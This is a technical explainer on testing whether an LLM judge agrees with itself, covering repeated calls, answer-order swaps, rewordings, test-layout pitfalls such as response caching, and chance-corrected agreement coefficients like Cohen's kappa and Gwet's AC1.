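# Measuring whether an AI judge agrees with itself: repeated calls, option order, wording and chance-corrected agreement

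## What it means for an AI judge to agree with itself

An AI judge is a large language model (LLM) that evaluates text. Developers give the model an instruction and one or more texts, and it returns a verdict, which can be a label, a score or a preference. Researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". It spread because human evaluation is slow and costly, and because open-ended questions, such as whether a summary is coherent or an answer is helpful, have no reference answer that a simple program could compare against. Research groups use judges to score benchmarks, companies use them to check their products, and developers use judges' preferences to train other models.

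All of these uses assume that the verdict depends on the text. If the same judge passes a summary in one call and fails it in the next, something other than the summary determined at least one of the verdicts. Here "judge" means the model together with its instruction and settings, since the same model can behave quite differently under another criterion. An item is the content being judged, and a call is one request to the judge about one item. Self-agreement is the share of items on which two calls to the same judge give the same verdict.

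### What a judge returns

Many judges attach a label from a short list, most often pass or fail. A request of this kind might read:

> Compare the summary with the article. Answer "pass" if the article supports every claim in the summary. Otherwise answer "fail".

Others give a score on an ordered scale:

> Rate the coherence of this summary from 1 (very poor) to 10 (very good). Give the number first, then your reasons.

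Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, scored news summaries with a longer request of this form. The remaining common format is a choice between answers:

> Here are a question and two answers, A and B. Which answer is more helpful? Reply "A", "B" or "tie".

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, called this pairwise comparison and weighed it against scoring. A scoring judge may miss a small difference between two answers that a direct comparison would reveal, but the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of systems. Six systems make 15 pairs for every question, and twenty make 190. A judge can also choose among more than two answers, as in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, where Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) had their judges pick the best of five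 by letter.

What counts as the same verdict depends on the verdict's format. Two labels either match or they don't. Scores can differ by degree, so a 7 followed by an 8 is a milder disagreement than a 7 followed by a 2, though a count of exact matches treats them alike. When the judge chooses between two answers, the tester has to compare the answers it picked rather than their letters. A judge that replies "A", then "B" after the answers swap places, has picked the same answer twice, but a script that compares letters would record a contradiction.

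### Testing a rater twice

Psychologists and physicians faced the same problem with questionnaires and human raters long before language models, and they usually check by measuring twice. *Validation of a German version of the International Hip Outcome Tool 12*, a study of a questionnaire for hip patients, defines test-retest reliability as the extent to which a patient whose condition has not changed gets the same result again. The main difficulty is choosing the interval, because people may repeat answers they remember if it is too short and may have changed if it is too long. The hip researchers waited at least two weeks. *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*, a study of a personality questionnaire, also treats about two weeks as too short for real change but long enough for people to forget their earlier answers.

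Raters who examine images are a closer parallel to an AI judge. For *Lateral Tibial Slope on Pre-Reconstruction MRI in ACL Graft Rerupture*, a radiologist and an orthopedic surgeon each measured the slope of the top of the shinbone on a set of knee scans. Four weeks later they measured the same anonymized scans again, without access to their first results. The neuroradiologists in *Bringing light to the reading room* waited more than six months before reading the same scans again, because an earlier study had found that readers recognize images they have seen recently.

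*The Reliability of the Microsoft Kinect and Ambulatory Sensor-Based Motion Tracking Devices*, a systematic review, applies a checklist from COSMIN, a set of standards for studies of health measurements. The checklist covers whether the patients were stable, whether the interval was appropriate, whether the conditions were similar, and whether the raters worked without knowledge of earlier scores. The first and last of these are easy to meet with an AI judge. A stored text does not change between calls, and the model has no knowledge of its earlier score unless the tester sends both requests in one conversation, because it works only from the current request.

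The second call can therefore follow the first within seconds. It should follow soon, because the judge itself may change. Norman, Rivera and Hughes caution in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) that hosted models drift as their providers update them, sometimes silently. A six-month gap keeps memory from influencing a radiologist's retest, but with a hosted model it would mix the judge's inconsistency with any changes the provider had made in the meantime.

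Keeping conditions similar across repeated calls takes care. Software often stores the response to a request and returns the stored copy when an identical request arrives (caching). A match with a stored copy is not evidence that the judge is consistent, so Norman and colleagues switched caching off for their repeated runs. Temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the output, also matters. At temperature 0 the model outputs the most probable continuation at every step, so repeated calls may return identical text. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty sent each judging request 100 times at several temperatures and got identical outputs at 0. They call this "fixed randomness" and don't count it as evidence of reliability. Their objection is only partly fair, because someone who always runs the judge at temperature 0 does get a repeatable verdict, if the outputs really are identical.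 But identical outputs hide how close the decision was, and a near-even decision may change when someone rewords the instruction.

### Agreement and correctness

An AI judge can agree with itself and still be wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI systems, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. The chapter separates agreement between different judges, between a judge and humans, and between a judge and itself. None of these establishes that a judgment is correct, because two judges can share an error, and so can a judge and a human. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty found that some researchers use "reliability" to mean agreement with humans, others use it to mean accuracy against known answers, and many use it without a rigorous definition.

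A judge that returns "pass" whatever it reads will always agree with itself. Suppose it labels 100 summaries, 20 of which contain an invented claim and should fail. All 100 labels stay the same when the request is repeated, when "fail" is listed before "pass" in the instruction, and when the instruction is reworded. A second judge with the same defect would also agree with it on all 100. A careful human who labels every summary correctly would agree with it on 80, which looks respectable in a results table even though the judge has caught none of the 20 bad summaries.

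*Wellbeing measures for workers*, a review of questionnaires, follows the older measurement literature in defining reliability as the proportion of the variance in a measure that reflects true differences between people. That proportion is undefined for the always-"pass" judge, because its verdicts have no variance. Chance-corrected coefficients are also undefined for such a judge, because the agreement expected by chance is already 100%.

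A judge that always picks the first answer agrees with itself perfectly when the tester repeats an identical request, but reverses its verdict every time the answers swap places. Real models can show a weaker form of this bias. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had a test-retest reliability of 0.992, yet its choices departed from an even split between the two positions by 19 percentage points.

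If every item has exactly one right verdict, a judge's disagreement with itself sets a minimum on its error rate. Wherever two calls disagree, at least one of them is wrong. If the verdicts differ on 20 of 100 items, at least 20 of the 200 verdicts are wrong, so the judge's average error rate over the two calls is at least 10%. In general, the average error rate is at least half the flip rate, which is the share of items whose verdict changes between two conditions. Calculating this minimum requires no human labels. The minimum doesn't apply where no verdict is uniquely right, for instance when the judge must choose between two equally good answers and may not declare a tie. A judge with a flip rate of zero can still have any error rate. This is why Norman and colleagues describe test-retest reliability as a "necessary but insufficient" property of a good judge.

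### Three ways to ask again

A perturbation is a declared change to the request that should leave the verdict unchanged. The smallest is a re-roll, in which the tester sends an identical request again. Self-agreement over re-rolls is called repeat agreement. If verdicts differ between re-rolls, randomness in the model or in the service that runs it decided some of them, and another call might have returned a different verdict. Repeat agreement is also the baseline for interpreting other perturbations. If 6% of verdicts flip when the request is unchanged, a flip rate of 8% under another perturbation is hardly evidence against the judge, but it would be strong evidence if verdicts never flipped on re-rolls.

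In an option swap, the tester keeps the wording and changes the order. For a choice, the two answers trade places. For a label, the instruction lists "fail" before "pass", and for a score, the scale can run from 10 down to 1. Flips beyond the baseline mean that the verdict depends on the order. If the flips mostly favor one place, the judge has a position bias, a systematic preference for that place regardless of what is in it. If they go both ways equally, it is more likely that the judge could barely tell the answers apart. Repeating the call in the same order cannot reveal a position bias, and overall accuracy can miss it too. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that on a balanced benchmark, where the better answer comes first half of the time, a preference for the first answer helps as often as it hurts.

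A rewording changes how the instruction is phrased but leaves the item untouched. If the verdicts change, a result such as "62% of the summaries passed" depends on the phrasing of the criterion, and another team that asked for the same thing in its own words might report something else. This is the hardest of these failures to interpret, because either the judge is inconsistent or the two phrasings differ in meaning. For example, "Is the summary accurate?" and "Does the summary contain any errors?" look like paraphrases, but a summary with one trivial slip might reasonably pass the first and fail the second.

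### Early findings, and how to read a percentage

The study by Zheng and colleagues that popularized LLM judges also included an early test of their consistency. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to write two similar answers to each opening question of MT-Bench, their set of 80 questions for chat assistants, and had three models compare the answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent results in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Claude-v1 favored the first answer in 75.0% of cases. The test was severe because even humans could not always tell the answers apart. Adding three worked examples to the instruction raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%, but the researchers warned that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy". For their own evaluations, they called the judge twice, once in each order, and counted contradictory results as a tie. *From Generation to Judgment*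 (2024), a survey, reports that researchers have since widely adopted this procedure. It prevents an answer from winning because of position bias, but it combines contradictory results with cases where the judge found the answers equally good, so a reader who sees only the final verdicts cannot tell how often the judge contradicted itself.

A year later, Stureborg and colleagues had GPT-4 rate summaries of news articles repeatedly and found that it agreed with itself less than human annotators agreed with one another. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.587 for GPT-4 and 0.659 for the annotators. Slight changes to the prompt also changed the scores. Both studies tested models from 2023 or earlier, so their figures should not be used as estimates for current judges.

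Alpha appears there instead of a plain percentage because percentages mislead by including agreement that arises by chance. A judge that ignores the text and passes 90% of items at random will return "pass" twice on 81% of items and "fail" twice on 1%, so it agrees with itself on 82% of items. This is its chance agreement. For a judge that passes half of the items at random, chance agreement is only 50%. A reported self-agreement of 84% would therefore be poor for a judge that passes 90% of items and substantial for one that passes half. Zheng and colleagues reported the corresponding figures for two random judges beside their own percentages, 33% with ties allowed and 50% without. Correcting for chance still leaves open how much agreement is enough. A usability criterion, the rule that fixes how much self-agreement a judge needs for a stated use, is informative only if the judge could have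 failed it. A threshold chosen after seeing the results therefore shows very little, because someone who has just measured 84% can find reasons for requiring 80%, and would have found reasons for requiring 75% had the result been 78%. Norman and colleagues instead wrote down seven predictions before running the newest models. One was that three models with built-in reasoning would all keep their position bias below 0.05, but only one of them did.

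## Declaring the perturbations and laying out the calls

Before the first call, the person running a self-agreement test writes a short document listing every setting that will stay the same and every change the test will introduce. Without it, a flipped verdict has too many possible causes.

### What stays fixed

Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, define a judge by six components: the exact version of the model, the template that formats the conversation, the rubric, the settings that control how the model picks its words, the parser that turns the reply into a verdict, and the service that runs the model. If any one of them changes, they treat the result as a new judge. For a judge that compares two answers, the declaration might read:

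> Every call uses the same dated model version directly through the provider's API, with one item per request and the response cache off. Temperature is 0, reasoning is off, and output is limited to 1,024 tokens. The parser accepts "A", "B" or "tie" as the whole reply and marks anything else as malformed. We vary the calls in three ways: we repeat the same request, swap the order of the two answers, and use one other wording of the instruction, which also gets a second call.

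The dated version matters because a short model name is often an alias. UK AISI's *Caching*, a documentation page for the evaluation software Inspect, warns that the same name may point to a different version as the provider releases updates. Saving the model name returned with each response also helps, but it won't reveal an update if the provider keeps the same name.

Some of these settings have large effects. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that a more detailed prompt lowered a judge's leniency by 28.9 percentage points and that switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points. Lower reasoning effort changed neither accuracy nor leniency on average, but individual verdicts can change in both directions without changing the average, so the reasoning setting still belongs in the declaration.

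The serving route is easy to overlook, but it can affect a judge's consistency. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on 880 items and ran one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, in two ways. It gave the same coherence score twice on 99.8% of summaries when called directly through the API, but on 68.4% when run through an agent harness, which is software that wraps the model and in this case sent the items in batches of fifty. A company that will run its judge inside a harness therefore can't rely on consistency measured through the API.

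Bellibatlu and colleagues gave all their judges the same limit of 1,024 output tokens, because a tight limit cuts off a judge that writes a preamble before its verdict. They set the temperature to 0 wherever they could, but Claude Opus 4.7 rejected the setting and ran at the provider's default. Exceptions like this should be recorded. In a discarded pilot, one misconfigured decoding parameter lowered repeat agreement to 86.4%, enough noise to hide the entire effect of rewording. The output showed no sign of the error.

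### Five calls for every item

Every item should go through every condition. For a judge that compares answers X and Y, the smallest layout that covers all three perturbations has five calls:

| Call | Wording | Order | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | first | X, Y | |
| 2. Re-roll | first | X, Y | with call 1: repeat agreement |
| 3. Option swap | first | Y, X | with call 1: effect of order |
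| 4. Rewording | second | X, Y | with call 1: effect of wording |
| 5. Re-roll of the rewording | second | X, Y | with call 4: repeat agreement under the second wording |

Call 5 is needed because a judge can be steadier under one wording than under another. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to pick the more relevant of two passages in the JudgeSense study, its repeat agreement was 89.3% under one wording and 68.5% under the other. A tester who had repeated only the steadier wording would have blamed the change of wording for flips that also occur when the less steady wording is repeated unchanged.

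With 200 items, the five-call layout takes 1,000 calls. A re-roll of the swapped request, which the table leaves out, would bring the total to 1,200. Crossing two wordings with two orders and calling the judge twice for each combination takes eight calls per item, or 1,600 in total, and also shows whether the judge's position bias depends on the wording. Each further wording with its own re-roll adds 400 calls to the five-call layout.

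The calls are rarely too expensive. At 1,000 tokens per request, 1,000 calls use a million input tokens. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) lists input prices of $0.24 per million tokens for Llama 4 Maverick and $5 for Claude Opus 4.5. Output tokens cost extra, and reasoning can produce many of them.

Some studies cross the conditions without repeating each call. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) had five judges evaluate every item in two orders under three rubrics, which makes 30 judgments per item. In place of repeated calls, it used the probability that the model assigned to each verdict, which is a good substitute where the provider exposes it. However, the rubrics would not all qualify as rewordings, because one makes any material error grounds for rejecting an answer, and a judge that follows it properly should sometimes change its verdict.

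Repeating the same prompt more times also cannot replace testing a second wording. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) reports that a judge can become more consistent across repeated calls while becoming less consistent across reworded prompts.

The tester draws the baseline order at random for each item, with X first for half of the items, so that the same system's answer does not always come first. Calls 1, 2, 4 and 5 all use that order. The calls should also be mixed in time. If all the baseline calls run on Monday and all the reworded ones on Tuesday, a change in the service overnight will look like an effect of wording. Usami and colleagues ran their first study in a predetermined sequence, which left it open to this problem, and later spread the conditions over twelve blocks of time. A simpler precaution is to send an item's five calls close together in random order,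 each in a fresh conversation.

### Translating verdicts back to answers

Because the swap test compares answers rather than letters, the log needs a permanent name for each answer and a record of which one stood first. The script should translate letters into names before it compares anything. Suppose X is first at baseline and Y is first after the swap:

| Baseline reply | Reply after swap | Translated | Reading |
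|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | X, then X | same answer chosen |
| A | A | X, then Y | same place chosen |
| tie | tie | tie, then tie | same verdict |
| A | tie | X, then tie | choice in one order only |

A quick check is to run a few pairs in which one answer is plainly better. The judge should pick the same answer both times in nearly all of them. If nearly all are recorded as reversals, the translation step is probably missing.

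Ties should have their own row because they can account for most of the changes. Usami and colleagues built 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements. Llama 3.1 8B chose the same position in both orders on 58 of them. Qwen2.5 32B did so on only 5, but on another 21 it declared a tie in one order and picked a winner in the other. Both kinds of change belong in the flip rate, but the second suggests a judge that was close to declaring a tie rather than one with a strong preference for a position. Anyone who scores contradictory results as ties, as Zheng and colleagues did, should count these changes first.

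Labels such as "pass" and "fail" keep their meaning when their order in the instruction changes, so the answers can be compared directly. But a rewording that reverses the question also reverses what the labels mean. An earlier version of JudgeSense included an instruction that asked whether a response contained errors, so "YES" meant the opposite of what it meant elsewhere, and judges that answered both questions correctly were counted as inconsistent. The apparent flip rate was almost identical for every judge, which pointed to a fault in the test because real inconsistency varies between models.

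### Mistakes in the layout

Response caching can easily ruin a test of repeated calls, because it can return a stored response instead of calling the judge again. When a user switches on caching in Inspect, it keeps responses for a week by default. It reuses a stored response if the model name, prompt, settings, tools and epoch number all match, where an epoch is one pass through the items. Two epochs of the same run therefore produce separate responses, unless someone has turned off matching by epoch. But a tester who reruns the whole evaluation within the week will get the first run's responses back.

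Swapped and reworded requests differ from the stored ones, so they reach the model, but the re-rolls do not. Repeat agreement therefore comes out at 100%, and every flip under the other perturbations appears to be caused by the perturbation. Real calls can also produce perfect repeat agreement, as they did for Llama 3.1 8B on coherence at temperature 0 in the JudgeSense study. Better signs of caching are replies that arrive almost instantly, no charge for the second call, and long explanations that match exactly at a temperature above 0. Providers' prompt caching is harmless here because it only avoids reprocessing the request, and the model still writes a new reply.

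Another mistake is to shuffle the answers between repeated calls. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two judges to compare each pair of responses 50 times, randomizing the order on each call, and reported a mean flip rate (the share of calls that depart from the majority verdict) of 13.6%. This figure mixes randomness with the effect of order. If the script records which response won, a judge that always picks the first answer will have a flip rate near 50%, even if its verdicts involve no randomness. So will a judge that always prefers the same response, if the script records the letter of the winning position instead. The paper describes "response A" both as the answer from one particular model and as the answer presented first, so a reader can't tell which was recorded. Researchers who logged the order can fix the problem by splitting the calls by order and counting flips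 within each group.

Wordings can also be confounded with items. In the extreme case, 100 items get one wording and the other 100 get another, so a difference in pass rates could come from the items or the wordings. JudgeSense has a milder version of this problem. It used two of five wordings for each item, so comparisons within an item are sound, but different items got different pairs of wordings. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore make no claim about which wording is most stable. In a table of items against wordings, this problem shows up as empty cells. Adding the correct verdicts to the table is also useful. In one of their rebuilds, the wordings rotated in step with the alternation of true and false statements, so the pair of wordings revealed the correct verdict.

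Items can also be too easy. If one answer is excellent and the other is gibberish, almost any judge will agree with itself, so near-perfect figures in every condition mean little. Yagubyan chose closely matched responses for this reason, and the judges' average scores for the two sides were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. But closely matched responses overstate how often verdicts flip in ordinary use. The items should be a sample of what the judge will see in practice. A group of close cases is a useful addition if the tester reports its results separately.

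### Refusals and unreadable replies

Some calls do not end in a verdict. Bellibatlu and colleagues divide these into refusals, which the provider marks as declined, and malformed replies, which the parser cannot match to an allowed verdict. On the passage task, which used medical texts, 1,000 calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 583 verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 malformed replies. Counting refusals as malformed would give a malformed rate of 41.7%, although only 22.4% of the calls that were not refused were malformed.

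Silently dropping these calls makes the judge look more consistent than it is. Suppose 180 of 200 items have a verdict under both wordings, and the verdicts match on 171. Self-agreement is 95% over those 180 items. Over all 200, it would be 85.5% if the missing 20 all disagreed and 95.5% if they all agreed. It is more honest to report that range, because the missing items are unlikely to be typical. For Sonnet, the range was 48.6% to 74.6%. A sign of silent dropping is that a paper compares fewer items than were sent to the judge, or doesn't report how many it compared.

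Bellibatlu and colleagues count a malformed reply as a disagreement. They exclude refusals from the main figure but report the range beside it, and they also count the items on which the judge refused under one wording and answered under the other. Treating refusal as another label would be a mistake, because a judge that refused everything would then agree with itself perfectly. The rule for malformed replies is strict but suits most uses, since an unreadable reply gives the user no verdict. It does require checking where the malformed replies occur. Sonnet's replies were malformed 32.7% of the time under one wording and 12.2% under the other, and some of the instructions had not explicitly limited the reply to a single letter, so much of the apparent effect of rewording came from the parser.

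Some parsers fall back to "tie" or "fail" when they can't read a reply. This inflates agreement, because two unreadable replies count as identical verdicts. For reasons like this, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) includes parse status and fallback behavior in its definition of a judge's reliability. Usami and colleagues decided in advance not to evaluate any judge with more than 1% invalid output. This rule excluded one model that picked the right answer in 98% of cases.

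### Changes that should alter the verdict

A judge that always replies "pass" would get perfect figures from the five-call layout, so the design also needs some edits that change the correct verdict. The tester can insert a claim that the article does not support into a summary that deserves to pass, or put a serious error into the better of two answers.

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven judges kept their verdicts after neutral edits and changed them after edits that mattered. The judges assessed scientific claims that might go further than their evidence. Some edits changed only the style, while others widened the claim, for instance from one river basin to all basins, or made it more confident by removing a "may". Human annotators decided whether an edit changed the correct verdict. The judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of the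 neutral edits but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. They changed their verdicts less often when an edit added confidence than when it widened the claim.

The two figures should be read together, because a judge that changes its verdict after any edit would score 100% on the edits that matter and 0% on the neutral ones. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found a less extreme case. When a safety policy was relaxed from strict to lenient, at least 99% of the verdicts that changed went from unsafe to safe, as expected. But the judges' verdicts also changed when the policy was reworded without changing its meaning.

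Giving the judge two identical answers is an easy extra test, since the only right verdict is a tie. In Usami and colleagues' main study, two Qwen models passed it on all 102 items. But a judge can also pass by declaring ties too readily. One of the two models did this under a strict instruction, so it picked the better answer only 58.8% of the time when the two answers differed.

One altered version of each item adds 200 calls. Writing the alterations and having people confirm them takes much longer than running the calls.

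### The Judge Reliability Harness

Dev and colleagues at the research institute RAND built an open-source tool to automate much of this work. It takes a dataset and a judge, has a language model write altered versions of the texts, checks them with another model, lets a person accept, edit or reject them, and sends them to the judge. The tool also saves the full configuration of each run for later audit, according to RAND's *Judge Reliability Harness Overview*.

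The label-flip test rewrites a response so that it clearly breaks the rubric or deserves the opposite label, and the verdict should change. In the other tests, the verdict should stay the same. The formatting tests add or remove blank lines, insert extra spaces or indent lines. The paraphrase test rewords the response, and the length tests expand or compress it without changing its content. Another test uses unchanged duplicates. The harness edits the text under judgment, whereas the five-call layout rewords the instruction, so the harness complements that layout but cannot replace it.

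The researchers tried the harness on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Two of the benchmarks, FORTRESS and HarmBench, ask for a yes-or-no verdict on harmful content, and PERSUADE asks for a score from 1 to 6 on student essays. These are the average shares of verdicts that matched the expected one:

| Test | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged duplicate | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
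| Formatting (three edits) | 72.5–82.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 35.0–52.5% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Longer version | 65.0% | 76.7% | 42.5% |
| Shorter version | 72.5% | not reported | 47.5% |
| Label flip | 50.0% | 63.3% | not run |

Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting disturbs judges more than paraphrase does, but comparison with the unchanged duplicates makes that doubtful as a general claim. On HarmBench, formatting lowered the figures by 6 to 18 points, and paraphrase did not lower them. On FORTRESS, paraphrase lowered them by 26 points and formatting by at most 11. On PERSUADE, the paraphrased essays matched the expected score more often than the unchanged ones.

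These percentages also measure whether a judge matches an expected score, rather than whether it agrees with itself. A judge that gives an essay a 3 every time, when the expected score is 4, fails every stability test. To isolate the effect of an edit, the tester has to compare the new verdict with the same judge's verdict on the original. The researchers selected only ten items from each of these three benchmarks, so one item moves a judge's result by ten percentage points. The text attributes the lowest paraphrase result, 40%, to one benchmark, and the appendix attributes it to another.

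No judge did best everywhere. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest average on FORTRESS (78.8%) and HarmBench (73.9%), but Gemini 2.5 Pro beat it on PERSUADE, 53.2% to 52.6%.

The fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, consists of records of AI agents working on harmful tasks. The harness edited 16 records to introduce a violation and 16 to remove one. Claude Opus 4.5 replaced Sonnet as a judge because Sonnet's scores often contradicted its reasoning. Opus caught 11 of the 16 introduced violations, and the other three judges caught 14 each. On the records with violations removed, Gemini judged 12 of 16 correctly and the others judged 15 each. Human reviewers had to change 14 of the 16 records with introduced violations before they could be used, partly because the model that wrote the edits avoided harmful content. Without that review, the judges would have been marked wrong for missing violations that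 the edits had failed to introduce.

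## Correcting agreement for chance

Each comparison in the five-call layout produces a small table of counts. For a pass/fail judge, the table shows how many items passed both times, how many failed both times, and how many changed in each direction. A chance-corrected coefficient subtracts chance agreement from the share of items that stayed the same, then divides by the most agreement there could be beyond chance:

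> coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The corrected score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. The 84% self-agreement in the earlier example gives a score of (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11 for a judge that passes 90% of items, and 0.68 for a judge that passes half.

Chance-corrected agreement also equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to chance disagreement. The judge with the 90% pass rate changed 16% of its verdicts, while a judge passing 90% of texts at random would have changed 18%. The observed disagreement was only a ninth lower than chance, so the chance-corrected agreement is about 0.11.

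Nobody observes chance agreement directly. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) points out that it follows from a model of how the verdicts would have been distributed without the agreement of interest, and different coefficients use different models. Experts have not settled on a model. *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) reports that they disagree even about whether chance agreement should depend on the number of labels, how unevenly the verdicts are spread over them, or the difficulty of the task.

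### How each coefficient defines chance

Suppose a judge passes 70% of 200 items in one call and 50% in the other, so that it passes 60% overall. These are the usual definitions of chance agreement and the values they give:

| Coefficient | Chance agreement | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Multiply each label's share in call 1 by its share in call 2, then add up | 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.500 |
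| Scott's pi | Square each label's share over both calls, then add up | 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.520 |
| Fleiss' kappa | As Scott's pi, with the shares taken over any number of calls | 0.520 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | As Scott's pi, but drawing two verdicts without replacement | 0.519 |
| Brennan-Prediger | 1 divided by the number of labels | 0.500 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Multiply each label's overall share by 1 minus that share, add up, and divide by the number of labels minus 1 | 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.480 |

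Cohen's kappa treats the two calls as two raters. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* explains that Cohen's chance term assumes the two raters pass different shares of the items, while the chance term in Scott's pi assumes they pass the same share.

Fleiss' kappa handles three or more calls. Its observed agreement is the share of pairs of calls that match. If an item receives four passes and one fail, 6 of its 10 pairs match, so it contributes 0.6. With two calls, the formula reduces to Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, although *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) describes it as a generalization of Cohen's kappa.

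For Krippendorff's alpha, chance agreement is the probability that two verdicts drawn at random from all 400, without replacement, match. This makes alpha slightly higher than pi, though with 200 items the difference is at most about 0.002. Alpha's main advantage is that it accepts missing verdicts, varying numbers of calls and different measures of the distance between two verdicts. For this reason, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) used it in *Rating Roulette* to measure how well judges agreed with themselves over repeated runs.

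The Brennan-Prediger coefficient assumes that a guessing judge would use every label equally often. With two labels, it is twice the observed agreement minus 1. Statisticians also call it Bennett's S, and they call the two-label version PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa). Its drawback is that labels the judge never uses still raise the coefficient. At 90% agreement, the coefficient is 0.80 with two labels, but adding eight labels that never occur raises it to 0.89.

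Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, introduced AC1 as a more stable alternative to pi and kappa. AC1 assumes that raters guess on only some items. The more one label dominates, the less guessing the formula assumes, so its chance-agreement term falls. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that this term can never exceed 0.5. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* wrongly describes the term as independent of how often raters use each label. It does depend on those frequencies, but it moves in the opposite direction from kappa's.

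### Two tables with the same raw agreement

The choice of coefficient hardly matters when the judge uses its labels about equally often. It matters a great deal when one label dominates. Here are two judges that each labeled 200 items twice:

| | Balanced judge | Lopsided judge |
|---|---|---|
| Pass, then pass | 90 | 175 |
| Fail, then fail | 90 | 5 |
| Pass, then fail | 10 | 10 |
| Fail, then pass | 10 | 10 |
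| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa, Scott's pi | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Brennan-Prediger | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Agreement on "pass" | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Agreement on "fail" | 0.90 | 0.33 |

The balanced judge passes half of the items in each call. Chance agreement is therefore at or very near 0.5 under every definition, and chance-corrected agreement is about (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

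The lopsided judge passes 185 of 200 items in each call, or 92.5%. For kappa and pi, chance agreement is 0.925² + 0.075² = 0.861, so both equal (0.90 − 0.861) / (1 − 0.861) = 0.28. For AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.925 × 0.075 = 0.139, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.139) / (1 − 0.139) = 0.88. Brennan-Prediger stays at 0.80 because neither the raw agreement nor the number of labels has changed.

Agreement on a single label is twice the number of items that received the label both times, divided by the total number of times the judge used it. The lopsided judge used "fail" 30 times, and 10 of those came from the five items that failed twice, so agreement on "fail" is 10/30 = 0.33. This figure is not corrected for chance, but it is easy to interpret. If an item gets a "fail" in one call, the probability that it gets a "fail" in the other is one in three.

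The R package irrCAC, available on CRAN, computes all of these coefficients from one table of counts.

### The dispute over lopsided data

In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti described high agreement with low kappa as a paradox. Researchers who use AI judges often encounter it, because one label dominates many of their datasets. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) compared GPT-4o's and humans' judgments of which documents are relevant to a search, a task in which few documents are. In groups of items dominated by one label, kappa fell toward zero but AC1 did not. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) used AC1 for the same reason, as did *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), which used a judge to label negotiators' moves.

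Their case against kappa is serious. Both judges in the table changed 20 verdicts out of 200, yet one scores 0.80 and the other, which passed nearly everything, scores 0.28. Kappa's chance term treats this second judge as if it might have guessed on every item, nearly always guessing "pass". But a judge that passes 175 sound summaries twice each was probably not guessing about most of them. Kappa is also sensitive to small changes when one label is rare. If just two of the 20 changed items had failed both times, the counts would be 175, 7, 9 and 9, and kappa would rise from 0.28 to 0.39, while AC1 would rise only from 0.88 to 0.89. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa.

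The same paper reports Vach and Gerke's objection that AC1 does not repair kappa, because it rests on a different model and so measures something else. With two labels, AC1's chance agreement for the lopsided judge, 0.139, equals the chance *disagreement* under Scott's pi, 1 − 0.861. A judge that guesses can therefore score well above zero. If it passed 92.5% of items at random, without reading any, it would agree with itself on 86.1% and earn an AC1 of 0.84, only 0.04 below the real judge's 0.88. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics* describes an AC1 of 0 as chance level, as with kappa, but a judge that guesses between two labels scores 0 only if it uses both equally often.

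The low kappa also reflects a real inconsistency. The lopsided judge failed 15 summaries in the first call and only five of those again in the second. Over the two calls, it failed 25 different summaries. A team using this judge to find bad summaries would get a mostly different list each time.

For testing an AI judge, the second argument is stronger. The correction is meant to distinguish a judge that responds to the text from one that doesn't, and a coefficient on which random guessing scores 0.84 cannot do that. Kappa is fragile here because 15 failing items provide so little information. The remedy is to collect more items that should fail, and to state that the resulting coefficient describes the enriched sample.

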